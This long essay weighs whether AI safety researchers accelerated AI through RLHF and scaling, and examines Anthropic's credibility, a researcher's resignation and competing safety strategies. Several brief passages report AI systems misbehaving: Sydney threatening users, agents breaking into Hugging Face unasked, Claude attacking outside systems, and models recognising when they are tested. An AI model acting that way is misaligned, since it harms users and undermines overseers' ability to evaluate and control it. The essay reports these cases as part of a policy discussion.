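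John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had co-written an early paper on AI safety, was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could look things up online. He argued that a model that could check its facts would be more honest, and several alignment researchers joined him. Another OpenAI researcher, commenting on *What just happened?*, recalls telling them at the time that this was not a good reason to work on it.

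ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a member of the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo was at OpenAI when ChatGPT launched but can't remember whether or how the team justified the launch on safety grounds. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users two months after the launch.

### The same steps at DeepMind and Anthropic

Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019. DeepMind's leaders preferred to train agents in virtual worlds because they thought language meant little without experience of the things it described. Irving replied that people had already put their experience into what they wrote, and warned his colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind fine-tuned with RLHF. Demis Hassabis had expected the method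 to be too simple to work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

DeepMind's safety researchers argued that they needed large models to study. Some also thought that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect rewards. Ngo doubts that people who really feared reinforcement learning would have been the first to add it to language models. But adding a little reinforcement learning to a model trained on human writing may well be safer than training an agent on rewards alone, so the argument that language models were safer isn't obviously a pretext.

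Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), criticised most alignment research for being speculative or dealing with specialised systems, and proposed tackling the problem directly now that capable general models existed. Ngo thinks this is backwards, because Anthropic had to create an assistant before it could align one. The company next used RLHF to make its assistant "helpful and harmless", and then replaced some of the human judgements with an AI system's. It held back the resulting assistant, Claude, until March 2023.

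### The case for a large effect

Ngo's main evidence is that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all helped to scale up language models and then made them usable with RLHF. He considers this a colossal failure to coordinate. At OpenAI, this work led to ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into the field. Ngo does not claim that this was bad for the world, because he says he can't reliably do the large-scale reasoning about consequences needed to judge that. He complains that people who set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities did a great deal for capabilities and rarely admitted it.

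A commenter reminded Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the laboratories' harshest critic, had praised the RLHF paper on summarising text when it appeared. Yudkowsky liked that the team had measured how their method broke down when they pushed it too hard. Ngo said this moved him a bit towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

Remmelt Ellen made a harsher case in 2025, arguing that Amodei and his colleagues had in effect been moderate accelerationists all along. Ellen relies heavily on Hao's reporting, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

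1. Microsoft was considering an investment in OpenAI in early 2019, but Bill Gates was unconvinced. That April, OpenAI's researchers showed him an improved GPT-2 that could summarise documents and answer some questions, and he dropped his opposition.
2. Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied the computer that trained GPT-3.
3. GPT-3 interested researchers elsewhere but didn't change their companies' plans. At Google, Jeff Dean proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model, and executives declined.
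4. Google, Meta and the large Chinese companies committed themselves to large language models only after ChatGPT.

Ellen therefore guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Ellen also warns that the post isn't a balanced analysis. It skips many details and concentrates on a small group who later founded, led or advised Anthropic, although Sutskever, Radford and Sam Altman also drove the scaling.

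The first step is the weakest. Microsoft might have invested without the demonstration, since its other executives already wanted to, and OpenAI might have found another backer. Ngo also rejects Hao's stronger claim that only OpenAI could have produced large language models. Chips kept getting cheaper, so a less ambitious company could eventually have afforded to train one.

A history of what safety researchers built will also miss what they kept to themselves. The pseudonymous researcher Janus knew that models reason better when they write out their steps. This was over a year before the technique became popular, and according to Ngo, Janus did not publicise it widely. A former member of the volunteer group EleutherAI reports having pushed the group to keep quiet about the same technique, but isn't sure this made any difference. In early 2023, researchers at a small group in Prague worked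 out how to turn chatbots into better agents, and wrote none of it up. If others soon find the same idea, neither keeping it secret nor publishing it changes the pace of AI much.

### How much did RLHF matter?

Christiano thinks people greatly overrate RLHF's effect on the AI industry. He guesses that his own work on it and on early language models, from 2017 to 2020, brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In his view, OpenAI could have made much the same ChatGPT with supervised fine-tuning, by training the model to imitate good conversations. ChatGPT caused a sensation because anyone could use it easily and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

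Ngo answers by quoting the InstructGPT result, adding in brackets that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that lost the comparison had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. If that were right, RLHF would have beaten Christiano's alternative even in a model with a hundredth of the parameters.

But Ngo has misread the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues' main chart shows how often labellers preferred each of the other models to a supervised 175-billion-parameter model. The small InstructGPT beat a different model, ordinary GPT-3 without any fine-tuning, even when the researchers put worked examples in GPT-3's prompt.

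Comparing models of the same size is fairer to Christiano. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the supervised model about 73% of the time and to ordinary GPT-3 85% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. So RLHF clearly helped, but a company without it could have got part of the improvement from supervised training.

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, suggested to Ngo that InstructGPT had partly learned the tastes of the people who graded it. Ngo accepts that this could shrink the hundredfold advantage a lot. Ouyang and colleagues tested for this with contractors who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. But they were still contractors doing the same job, and ordinary customers might judge differently.

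Oliver Habryka argued with Christiano about this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka thought RLHF gave companies much finer control over a chatbot, which let them stop it from saying offensive things. His best example was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF. Christiano thought Microsoft had just done a poor job, and that good supervised training would have avoided much of the trouble. Neither knew for certain how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

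Two of OpenAI's models allow a better comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers had rated highest, and used full RLHF for text-davinci-003. Christiano saw a real but modest difference between them. But OpenAI may have also changed the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Another commenter mentioned Character.AI, whose chatbots impressed people and seemed to rely on prompting and fine-tuning with role-play dialogue, but nobody could rule out that the company had also used RLHF.

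Habryka and Christiano also tried to estimate the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka guessed that it had added about $10 billion to AI investment, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, or 2% to 5%. If progress were proportional to money, a year of this extra spending would add between one and two and a half weeks of progress. Christiano expected diminishing returns and estimated less than a week. For all the effects of releasing ChatGPT, he guessed 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16, because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI and that Microsoft and Google would race each other.

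Both men were writing in early 2023, and AI investment has since grown much larger. Ngo cites a calculation that it made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Unless most of that investment would have happened anyway, the $10 billion figure was much too low.

Christiano rejected the argument that his work had no effect because others would have invented RLHF eventually, telling a commenter that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". He also conceded that there was a better case against safety researchers for helping to train language models in the first place. That concession considerably weakens the defence of the group, because Amodei and Irving justified training those models partly by the need to do RLHF on them.

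### The overhang argument

Some people accept that safety researchers sped AI up but think the speedup made it less dangerous. They argue that if nobody had trained large language models for several years, chips would still have kept improving. Whoever then trained one would have had a large stock of cheap, unused computing power, called an overhang, and capabilities might have jumped before anyone could react. Christiano wrote that he would much rather the first AI systems able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because slower spending now leaves more room for a sudden increase later.

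A made-up example shows the tradeoff in the argument. Suppose dangerous AI needs 64 times as much compute as anyone uses today. Once a race starts, budgets double every year. The compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, whether or not there is a race. A race that starts today reaches dangerous AI in four years. If the race starts four years from now, a dollar will already buy four times as much compute, so the race takes only two years and eight months. Waiting would therefore delay dangerous AI by two years and eight months but shorten the race by sixteen months.

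Which of these is better depends on when people do the most useful safety work. Christiano expects them to do nearly all of it with systems close to being dangerous, because only those will show problems such as deliberate deception. Someone who puts more hope in theory or legislation would prefer the later date.

Ngo objects that overhang arguments made it too easy for people to defend whatever they already wanted to do. People used these arguments to justify faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness, always assuming that some other input would keep progress slow. Eventually the supply of chips was the only input left that could do so, and the race has increased that too. In the example above, chips improve at the same rate with or without a race. But if the race draws money into chip factories, starting early adds to the computing power available later, which reduces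 the benefit of a longer race.

Ngo had heard Altman argue that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang. He stopped believing Altman was sincere when he learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang.

Many safety researchers also now take seriously the idea that AI could improve its own algorithms very quickly without more chips. Ngo thinks this defeats the overhang argument, since hardware would no longer limit progress. One commenter disagreed, saying that the argument was always about how fast AI improves at a given level of ability, and that a system improving itself would still do so more slowly with fewer chips. Another replied that self-improvement now looks likely to arrive just as the chip supply is growing fastest, so early progress used up the overhang at about the worst possible time.

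The overhang argument is coherent, but it depends on the supply of chips being largely independent of the race, and since ChatGPT the supply plainly hasn't been. Even some people who defend doing safety work at the companies have abandoned the argument. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI systems people can't easily check, called such arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

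Marks defends the research on other grounds. He agrees that alignment research speeds up commercial AI, and thinks this is unavoidable because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults. But he wants critics to count the benefits too. Today's models mostly don't do the damage they could, write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, and are useful for research that can't be graded automatically. All of this could have turned out worse if companies had reached the same capabilities another way.

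Ngo accepts that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of them to luck. It does look partly like luck that models reason in readable text, since this follows from training them on human writing, which companies did because it worked. Models also usually refuse obviously harmful requests, but that is due more to deliberate training, much of it using methods that alignment researchers developed.

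### "Someone else would have done it"

Nearly every defence relies on the claim that somebody else would soon have done the same. The guesses below are hard to compare, partly because they differ in what they remove from history.

| Who made the guess | What they remove | How much later AI would have come |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
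| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
| A commenter on Ngo's post | The safety community's contribution | At most 24 to 48 months |
| Ellen | OpenAI | At least a few years, for a product like ChatGPT |

These guesses could all be roughly right. Suppose three safety-motivated laboratories, A, B and C, would reach a milestone at months 0, 6 and 12, and the first outsider would reach it at month 24. The milestone arrives when the fastest remaining developer reaches it.

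| Who stays out | Who gets there first | Month | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | 0 | None |
| Only A | B | 6 | 6 months |
| Only B | A | 0 | None |
| Only C | A | 0 | None |
| A and B | C | 12 | 12 months |
| A, B and C | The outsider | 24 | 24 months |

B and C can truthfully say that their work made no difference to the date of the milestone. A can say that somebody else would have reached it within six months. The three individual effects add up to six months, but together the laboratories brought the milestone forward by 24. The sum misses the other 18 months because each individual effect is calculated on the assumption that the other two laboratories would have done their work anyway.

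The Shapley value is a standard way for economists to divide up a joint effect. It averages what each member adds on joining the group, across every order in which the members could have joined. In this example, A gets 13 months, B gets 7 and C gets 4. All three were at least 12 months ahead of the outsider, so they split the first 12 months equally. A and B split the next six, and A alone gets the last six. This method divides responsibility but doesn't predict what would happen if one laboratory quit. If C alone stayed out, the milestone would still arrive at month 0.

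Ngo argues that something like this happened with ChatGPT. If its makers thought somebody else would release a chatbot, the most likely candidates were other people worried about AI, at DeepMind and Anthropic, who were telling themselves the same thing. Christiano and Habryka discussed a case of the same problem without naming it. Christiano said that Schulman's team would have built ChatGPT with or without earlier work on RLHF. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have listened to a good argument against it. He would have found RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano's circle more persuasive as evidence.

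The example leaves out the influence that real laboratories have on one another. Irving took what he had learned at OpenAI to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so if A had stayed out, B and C might have been slower or might never have existed. Outsiders also learned from the laboratories. If they needed to see GPT-3 and ChatGPT to know what was possible, removing all three laboratories would delay the milestone by more than the outsider's apparent lag.

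Outsiders seem to have been fairly close technically. Nvidia trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and Microsoft trained one with 17 billion six months later. If outsiders had kept doubling the size every six months, they would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion around October 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing passed that size the same month, but by then the two companies could learn from GPT-3. Two models are too few to establish a reliable trend. Both also came after GPT-2, which the companies could learn from, so OpenAI's true lead was probably longer.

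For chatbots the gap looks even smaller. Google researchers outside DeepMind had a fluent chatbot called LaMDA by 2021, but Google didn't release it. Two engineers who had worked on it left to start Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Outsiders mostly lacked a large company willing to release a general assistant to the public and then spend billions improving it, and ChatGPT showed that doing so would pay.

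A delay of one to three years for the whole group therefore seems more plausible than one of a few weeks or a decade. This is a rough judgement about language models and chatbots. AGI might have been delayed by less, because latecomers could have used cheaper chips to make up some of the time.

### What would narrow the estimate

Internal records from Google, Microsoft and Meta would help most. Budgets and plans from 2019 to 2022 would show how much these companies meant to spend on language models before ChatGPT, and why Google kept LaMDA to itself. Records of which projects began before their leaders had seen GPT-2 or GPT-3 would be especially useful. Projects that were already heading toward a large model are good evidence that somebody else would have built one anyway, while imitations are evidence for Ellen's side. Musk's lawsuit has already made many of OpenAI's early emails public,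 but Google, Microsoft and Meta have had less reason to publish theirs.

To settle the dispute about RLHF, researchers could train two versions of one open-weight base model on the same budget, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with RLHF, and give both to ordinary users without saying which was which. If people kept using both about equally, Christiano would be right that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success.

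Neither kind of evidence would show whether speeding AI up was a mistake, because that depends on how dangerous AI is at a given level of ability and whether the early work made it less dangerous. Marks and Ngo disagree about this. Settling it would require comparing today's models with equally capable ones that companies built without help from alignment researchers, and no frontier developer has built its models that way.

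## How do these disputes affect strategy and trust?

If the people most afraid of AI helped to speed it up, it doesn't follow that their fear was insincere or that the danger isn't real. Whether advanced AI could kill everyone depends on the technology, not on whether Dario Amodei or Sam Altman deserves trust. The warnings could be true and the people giving them could still be the wrong people to build advanced AI, which is roughly what Anthropic's harshest critics in the safety movement now think.

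A developer's motives can't refute an argument about risk. If Anthropic argues that an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, anyone can check the reasoning, and its quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. Motives matter when the public has to take the company's word for something. In October 2026, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" when it tested whether its models help people make biological weapons. Readers who haven't seen the data have to decide how honest Anthropic is.

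A company's statements are most credible when they hurt the company. Anthropic's admission that its bioweapons filters had been off for contractors for 11 months is easier to believe than an assurance that Claude is safe. But people disagree about whether AI companies' warnings about AI in general hurt or help the companies.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Some sceptics think AI companies talk about threats to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Customers who believe a system might take over the world would presumably also believe it can do ordinary work such as accounting.

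The dates count against the idea that the companies invented the fear for this purpose. Shane Legg was already afraid of AI in 2011, when DeepMind had nothing to sell. But a sincere belief can later become useful to a company. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This proves little either way, because companies selling shares routinely list a wide range of risks.

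Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, makes a different charge, which doesn't require anyone to be lying. He argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down gave the companies free publicity by announcing that AGI was near. In his account, investors made the companies enormously rich on a promise they hadn't kept, and the White House came to believe that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He thinks this partly explains why Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, was so aggressive when Anthropic refused his terms.

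Marcus's argument depends on the warnings having raised the companies' value and on AGI not having been near. He doesn't estimate how much value the warnings added. They probably helped, but investment took off after ChatGPT, which people could try for themselves. Later events have weakened his claim that AGI was not near. In a passage he drafted in summer 2025, Marcus was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models acted autonomously. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to, and by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI development work.

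Marcus wants much more work on safety even if AGI is 10 or 20 years away, and he worries that after too many false alarms nobody will listen to a real one.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen accused the companies of wanting protection from competitors. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that Baptists want laws against selling alcohol because they think drinking is wicked, while bootleggers want them because the laws remove their legal competition. Andreessen compared people sincerely worried about AI to the Baptists and AI chief executives to the bootleggers. He said the executives hoped for a small cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source software. He added that anyone paid to spread panic about AI was probably a bootlegger too.

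The comparison is useful, but it says nothing about whether the Baptists are right. Alcohol does harm people, whoever profits from banning it.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, spared companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

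The exemption matters because when regulation protects large firms, it usually does so through fixed costs. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $100 million spends 10%. A large firm might welcome a rule that binds it if the rule hurts its smaller rivals more. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold removes most of that advantage.

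Anthropic has since asked for much stricter rules. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says the company also helped pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and proposes treating frontier models like aircraft:

1. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.
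2. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in those areas, with protections against political favouritism.
3. Developers would have to protect their model weights and promptly report serious incidents.

These rules could cost Anthropic a great deal, because a blocked release would do the most harm to whichever company had the strongest model to sell. That fits poorly with Sacks's theory. The security rule, however, would benefit Anthropic. A developer can't protect weights it gives away, so depending on how legislators wrote the rule, it could stop Meta or Amazon from releasing their best models openly.

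The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress gave its critics better evidence. It would have replaced much state law, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, thought it set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas in legislative language, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when a company circulates a bill, it is asking for what the bill contains, so the omissions show what it would settle for.

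Neither a wish to shut out rivals nor a concern for safety fully explains Anthropic's record. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed, which it would hardly have done if it only wanted to shut out rivals. But it was less careful about overriding state laws than a company interested only in safety would have been.

Another version of the charge accepts that Anthropic is sincere. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to aggressively favour its business and even to challenge the US government. People who think the world is safer if they win can justify almost anything that helps them win, so evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere does not answer this criticism.

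### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

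*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

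Coxon gave up less than some headlines implied. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares vest after six, so he left before he owned any. He still holds equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what would happen next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He thought colleagues were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pushing ahead.

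Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that it was unclear whether current work would produce one.

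Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, not a measurement. His statement about the missing plan is more informative, because it is his job to know whether there is one and the admission embarrassed his employer weeks before the company filed to go public. Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed at Anthropic, vouches for Hubinger's sincerity in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, starting long before anyone got rich from language models.

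Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and no safety paper has had a comparable audience. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with the post and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

### What a resignation proves

Bayes' rule shows how much an act like Coxon's should change an observer's view of whether somebody is sincere. The odds of sincerity after the act equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probability that a sincere person would do it to the probability that an insincere person would.

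Suppose an observer starts with even odds that an AI researcher really believes AI could cause a catastrophe. All the numbers below are invented.

| What the researcher does | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Ratio | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a public warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 57% |
| Resigns and gives up valuable equity | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 | 91% |
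| Resigns but keeps shares in another AI company | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Stays in the job | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 49% |

Signing a warning requires almost no sacrifice and makes the signatory look responsible, so many insincere people would do it too. Hardly anyone resigns, but in this example a sincere person is ten times as likely to resign as an insincere one, and that ratio determines how strongly resigning indicates sincerity. The third row is closer to Coxon's case if his OpenAI shares gave him a reason to talk up the industry. They may not have, since a ban on superintelligence would presumably make those shares worth less.

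The last row matters for people like Hubinger because critics sometimes ask why anyone who thought AI might kill everybody would keep building it. If 95% of people who sincerely think this would stay, then staying is almost no evidence that they are insincere.

None of these figures is the probability that the belief is true. An observer can be 91% sure that a researcher's alarm is sincere and still think the researcher is wrong, since people have sincerely predicted many catastrophes that didn't happen. Sincere alarm is evidence of danger only if insiders are more likely to be alarmed when the danger is real. Suppose 60% of them would be alarmed if the risk were high and 40% if it were low. One sincerely alarmed insider would then raise an observer's estimate that the risk is high from 50% to 60%. A hundred more might add little, because people who already feared AI were especially likely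 to join Anthropic, and they had mostly read the same arguments.

What insiders report deserves more weight than how worried they are. Coxon told Mills that models now recognize when researchers are testing them and reason about it, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. Outside evaluators with access to the models' reasoning can check that claim, whatever they think of his motives.

### Four strategies

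People who accept the warnings still have to decide whether to work inside a leading laboratory, fund or found a more careful one, pressure the companies from outside, or campaign for a binding halt.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move of the first kind, to help design Claude's character. The usual argument for such a move is that the company will train the model anyway, so it is better if somebody careful does the work. Insiders also learn things that outsiders can't, and Hubinger's reply shows that some of them are free to talk about what they learn. The main objection is that a safety team can usually make a release less dangerous but can't stop it. Jan Leike ran such a team at OpenAI and still struggled to get computing power. People who own millions of dollars of company stock also have a strong financial reason to believe that their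 replacements would be worse. And if a researcher is easy to replace, joining does little good, and neither does quitting unless it is done publicly, which is why Coxon's resignation had an effect.

Amodei, who argues for a "race to the top", is the leading advocate of building a careful laboratory. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) grants in his favour that commercial success brings influence over policy, that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices, and that few other people have set out a complete plan.

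But CA23 argues that the plan is deeply flawed. In its reading, Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, use up its lead on alignment research, and then continue to superintelligence in the hope of a "pivotal act", a decisive step that makes the world safe from other AI projects. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a month is at most a twelfth of that time.

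Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than the next company. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice, and he thinks Amodei has failed in that duty. By Soares's account, when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic. Coxon, who had left the company that month, almost immediately rejected Amodei's version.

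Benton chose to push for change from outside the companies. He left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post prompted him to write about it, and was about to join METR. He thinks even holding AI to its current pace could be a win, and that the technical means to do it are within reach. But companies lack political backing, and they lack legal cover because an agreement to slow down together could break competition law. He doubts the political backing will come while the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies". So he wants them to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near misses as well as accidents, and submit to independent checks against minimum standards.

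Outside evaluators are not paid to agree with the company, but they can review only what it shows them. METR encountered this limit when Anthropic redacted its November report. An evaluator who depends on continued access also has a reason to avoid antagonizing the company.

MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI want a binding halt. Its attraction is that nobody would have to trust Anthropic, OpenAI or anyone else to hold back while others carry on. If the law stopped everyone, companies could no longer use the excuse that a worse company would do it. Enforcement would be hard but perhaps not hopeless, because a handful of companies own most of the world's AI chips, and inspectors could start with them. China would still have to agree, and as algorithms improve, smaller collections of chips, which are easier to hide, would be enough to break the ban.

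Amodei thinks a halt is premature. He writes that laws should deal with the dangers emerging now, but that the most powerful systems may one day resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that stricter measures might then be needed. His critics reply that a law passed after superintelligence exists will be too late.

Some opponents of a halt differ from its supporters in their values as well as their forecasts. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Matthew Barnett, who puts himself on the accelerationist side, asks how bad it would be if slower AI delayed medicines that could have saved our ageing parents. He cares mainly about people alive now and doesn't particularly favour humans over AIs in the distant future. Another commenter, Logan Riggs, calculates how much delay is justified if only people alive now count. About 1% of people die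 each year, so if AI would end death, a year's delay is worth it when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. Riggs thinks the total risk is about 10%, which would justify some delay but not an indefinite one. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a far longer delay.

The companies' record can't settle a disagreement about values, but it bears on the rest of the argument.

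| Strategy | A finding that would favour it | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside a laboratory | Safety staff stopped or changed particular models, and their likely replacements would not have | Managers overruled them whenever a delay was expensive |
| Fund or found a careful one | Rivals copied its costly precautions, and this outweighed any speed it added | It dropped its promises under the same pressure as everyone else |
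| Press from outside | Companies changed course after criticism, outside evaluations or new laws | Companies kept control of what outsiders could see and publish |
| Seek a binding halt | Voluntary restraint failed again and again, and inspectors could detect large training runs | Secret projects could carry on, or governments used the ban to build AI alone |

The strategies also help one another to some extent. Evaluators need people inside the laboratories who will talk to them, and legislators listen to people who have left. But the strategies conflict over Anthropic. People who want to build influence at a careful laboratory need it to succeed, while those who want a halt may see that success as the main obstacle.

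### The break with Anthropic

That conflict became public on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety and about 90 individuals published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses safety branding to court investors and staff, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

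The signatories included people who usually oppose one another. Soares signed, as did Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Geoffrey Irving, who had helped bring RLHF to language models at OpenAI and DeepMind. So did Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, and Émile Torres and Marcus, who have spent years attacking the doomers. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, that the signatories disagreed on almost everything but were all wary of a company that had convinced itself its own power was good for everyone.

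Some signatories have interests of their own. Verdon sells AI hardware, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another company, River AI. Their motives don't make the statement false, just as Anthropic's motives don't make its warnings about AI false, so the charges have to be judged on the evidence. The charge of racing is fair, since Anthropic has led the field for much of the year. The word "quietly" is unfair as a description of the most important change, because Anthropic announced the end of its duty to pause and published its reasons. However, it called an earlier cut to its security standard a minor revision.

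The Future of Life Institute published its own condemnation the same day, in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute's index had ranked Anthropic first a few months earlier, but with a grade of only C+.

On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and police arrested about four of them, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Coxon spoke at the protest. Some protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, while others were more worried about an AI bubble. The protest outside Nasdaq in New York had even less to do with the safety movement. Its organisers included climate campaigners, socialists and a group called Stop Funding Billionaires, according to Hendrix's *No Bailout for the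 AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (2026).

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic has the best safety ratings, but it may well be the first company to reach superintelligence. The researchers' view makes more sense if the danger comes mainly from whoever gets there first.

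Amodei had given Anthropic's side in October, in his answer to Calvin. Calvin had listed nine things that made him doubt the company, including $500 billion of computing deals, its heavy spending on automating AI research, and a letter in which it told Congress that a misconfiguration explained Claude's attacks on outside systems better than "misaligned goals" did. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. Calvin also objected to the company's comment after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

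Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the draft bill better. He called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace, and said the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy had been necessary for flexibility. His own list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money in the past year included backing SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, holding back Mythos, using aggressive filters against bioweapons, refusing the Pentagon's terms and refusing to sell to Chinese-based companies. He thought these far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

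Some of those items are better evidence than others. Anthropic's support for limits on chip exports to China, for example, is weaker evidence because the limits hold back its Chinese competitors. But it's hard to find a selfish motive for defying the Pentagon. Amodei welcomed the criticism, writing that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day".

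Many people who fear AI still work at Anthropic, and others outside it have stopped short of calling it an enemy. Benton, who left, said his complaint was "not about one particular company". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic can be the best available developer and still not be good enough, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. Anthropic's faults look fixable if alignment mostly requires care and competence, but being the most careful company won't be enough if it requires ideas that nobody has had yet, as Hubinger's reply to Coxon suggests.
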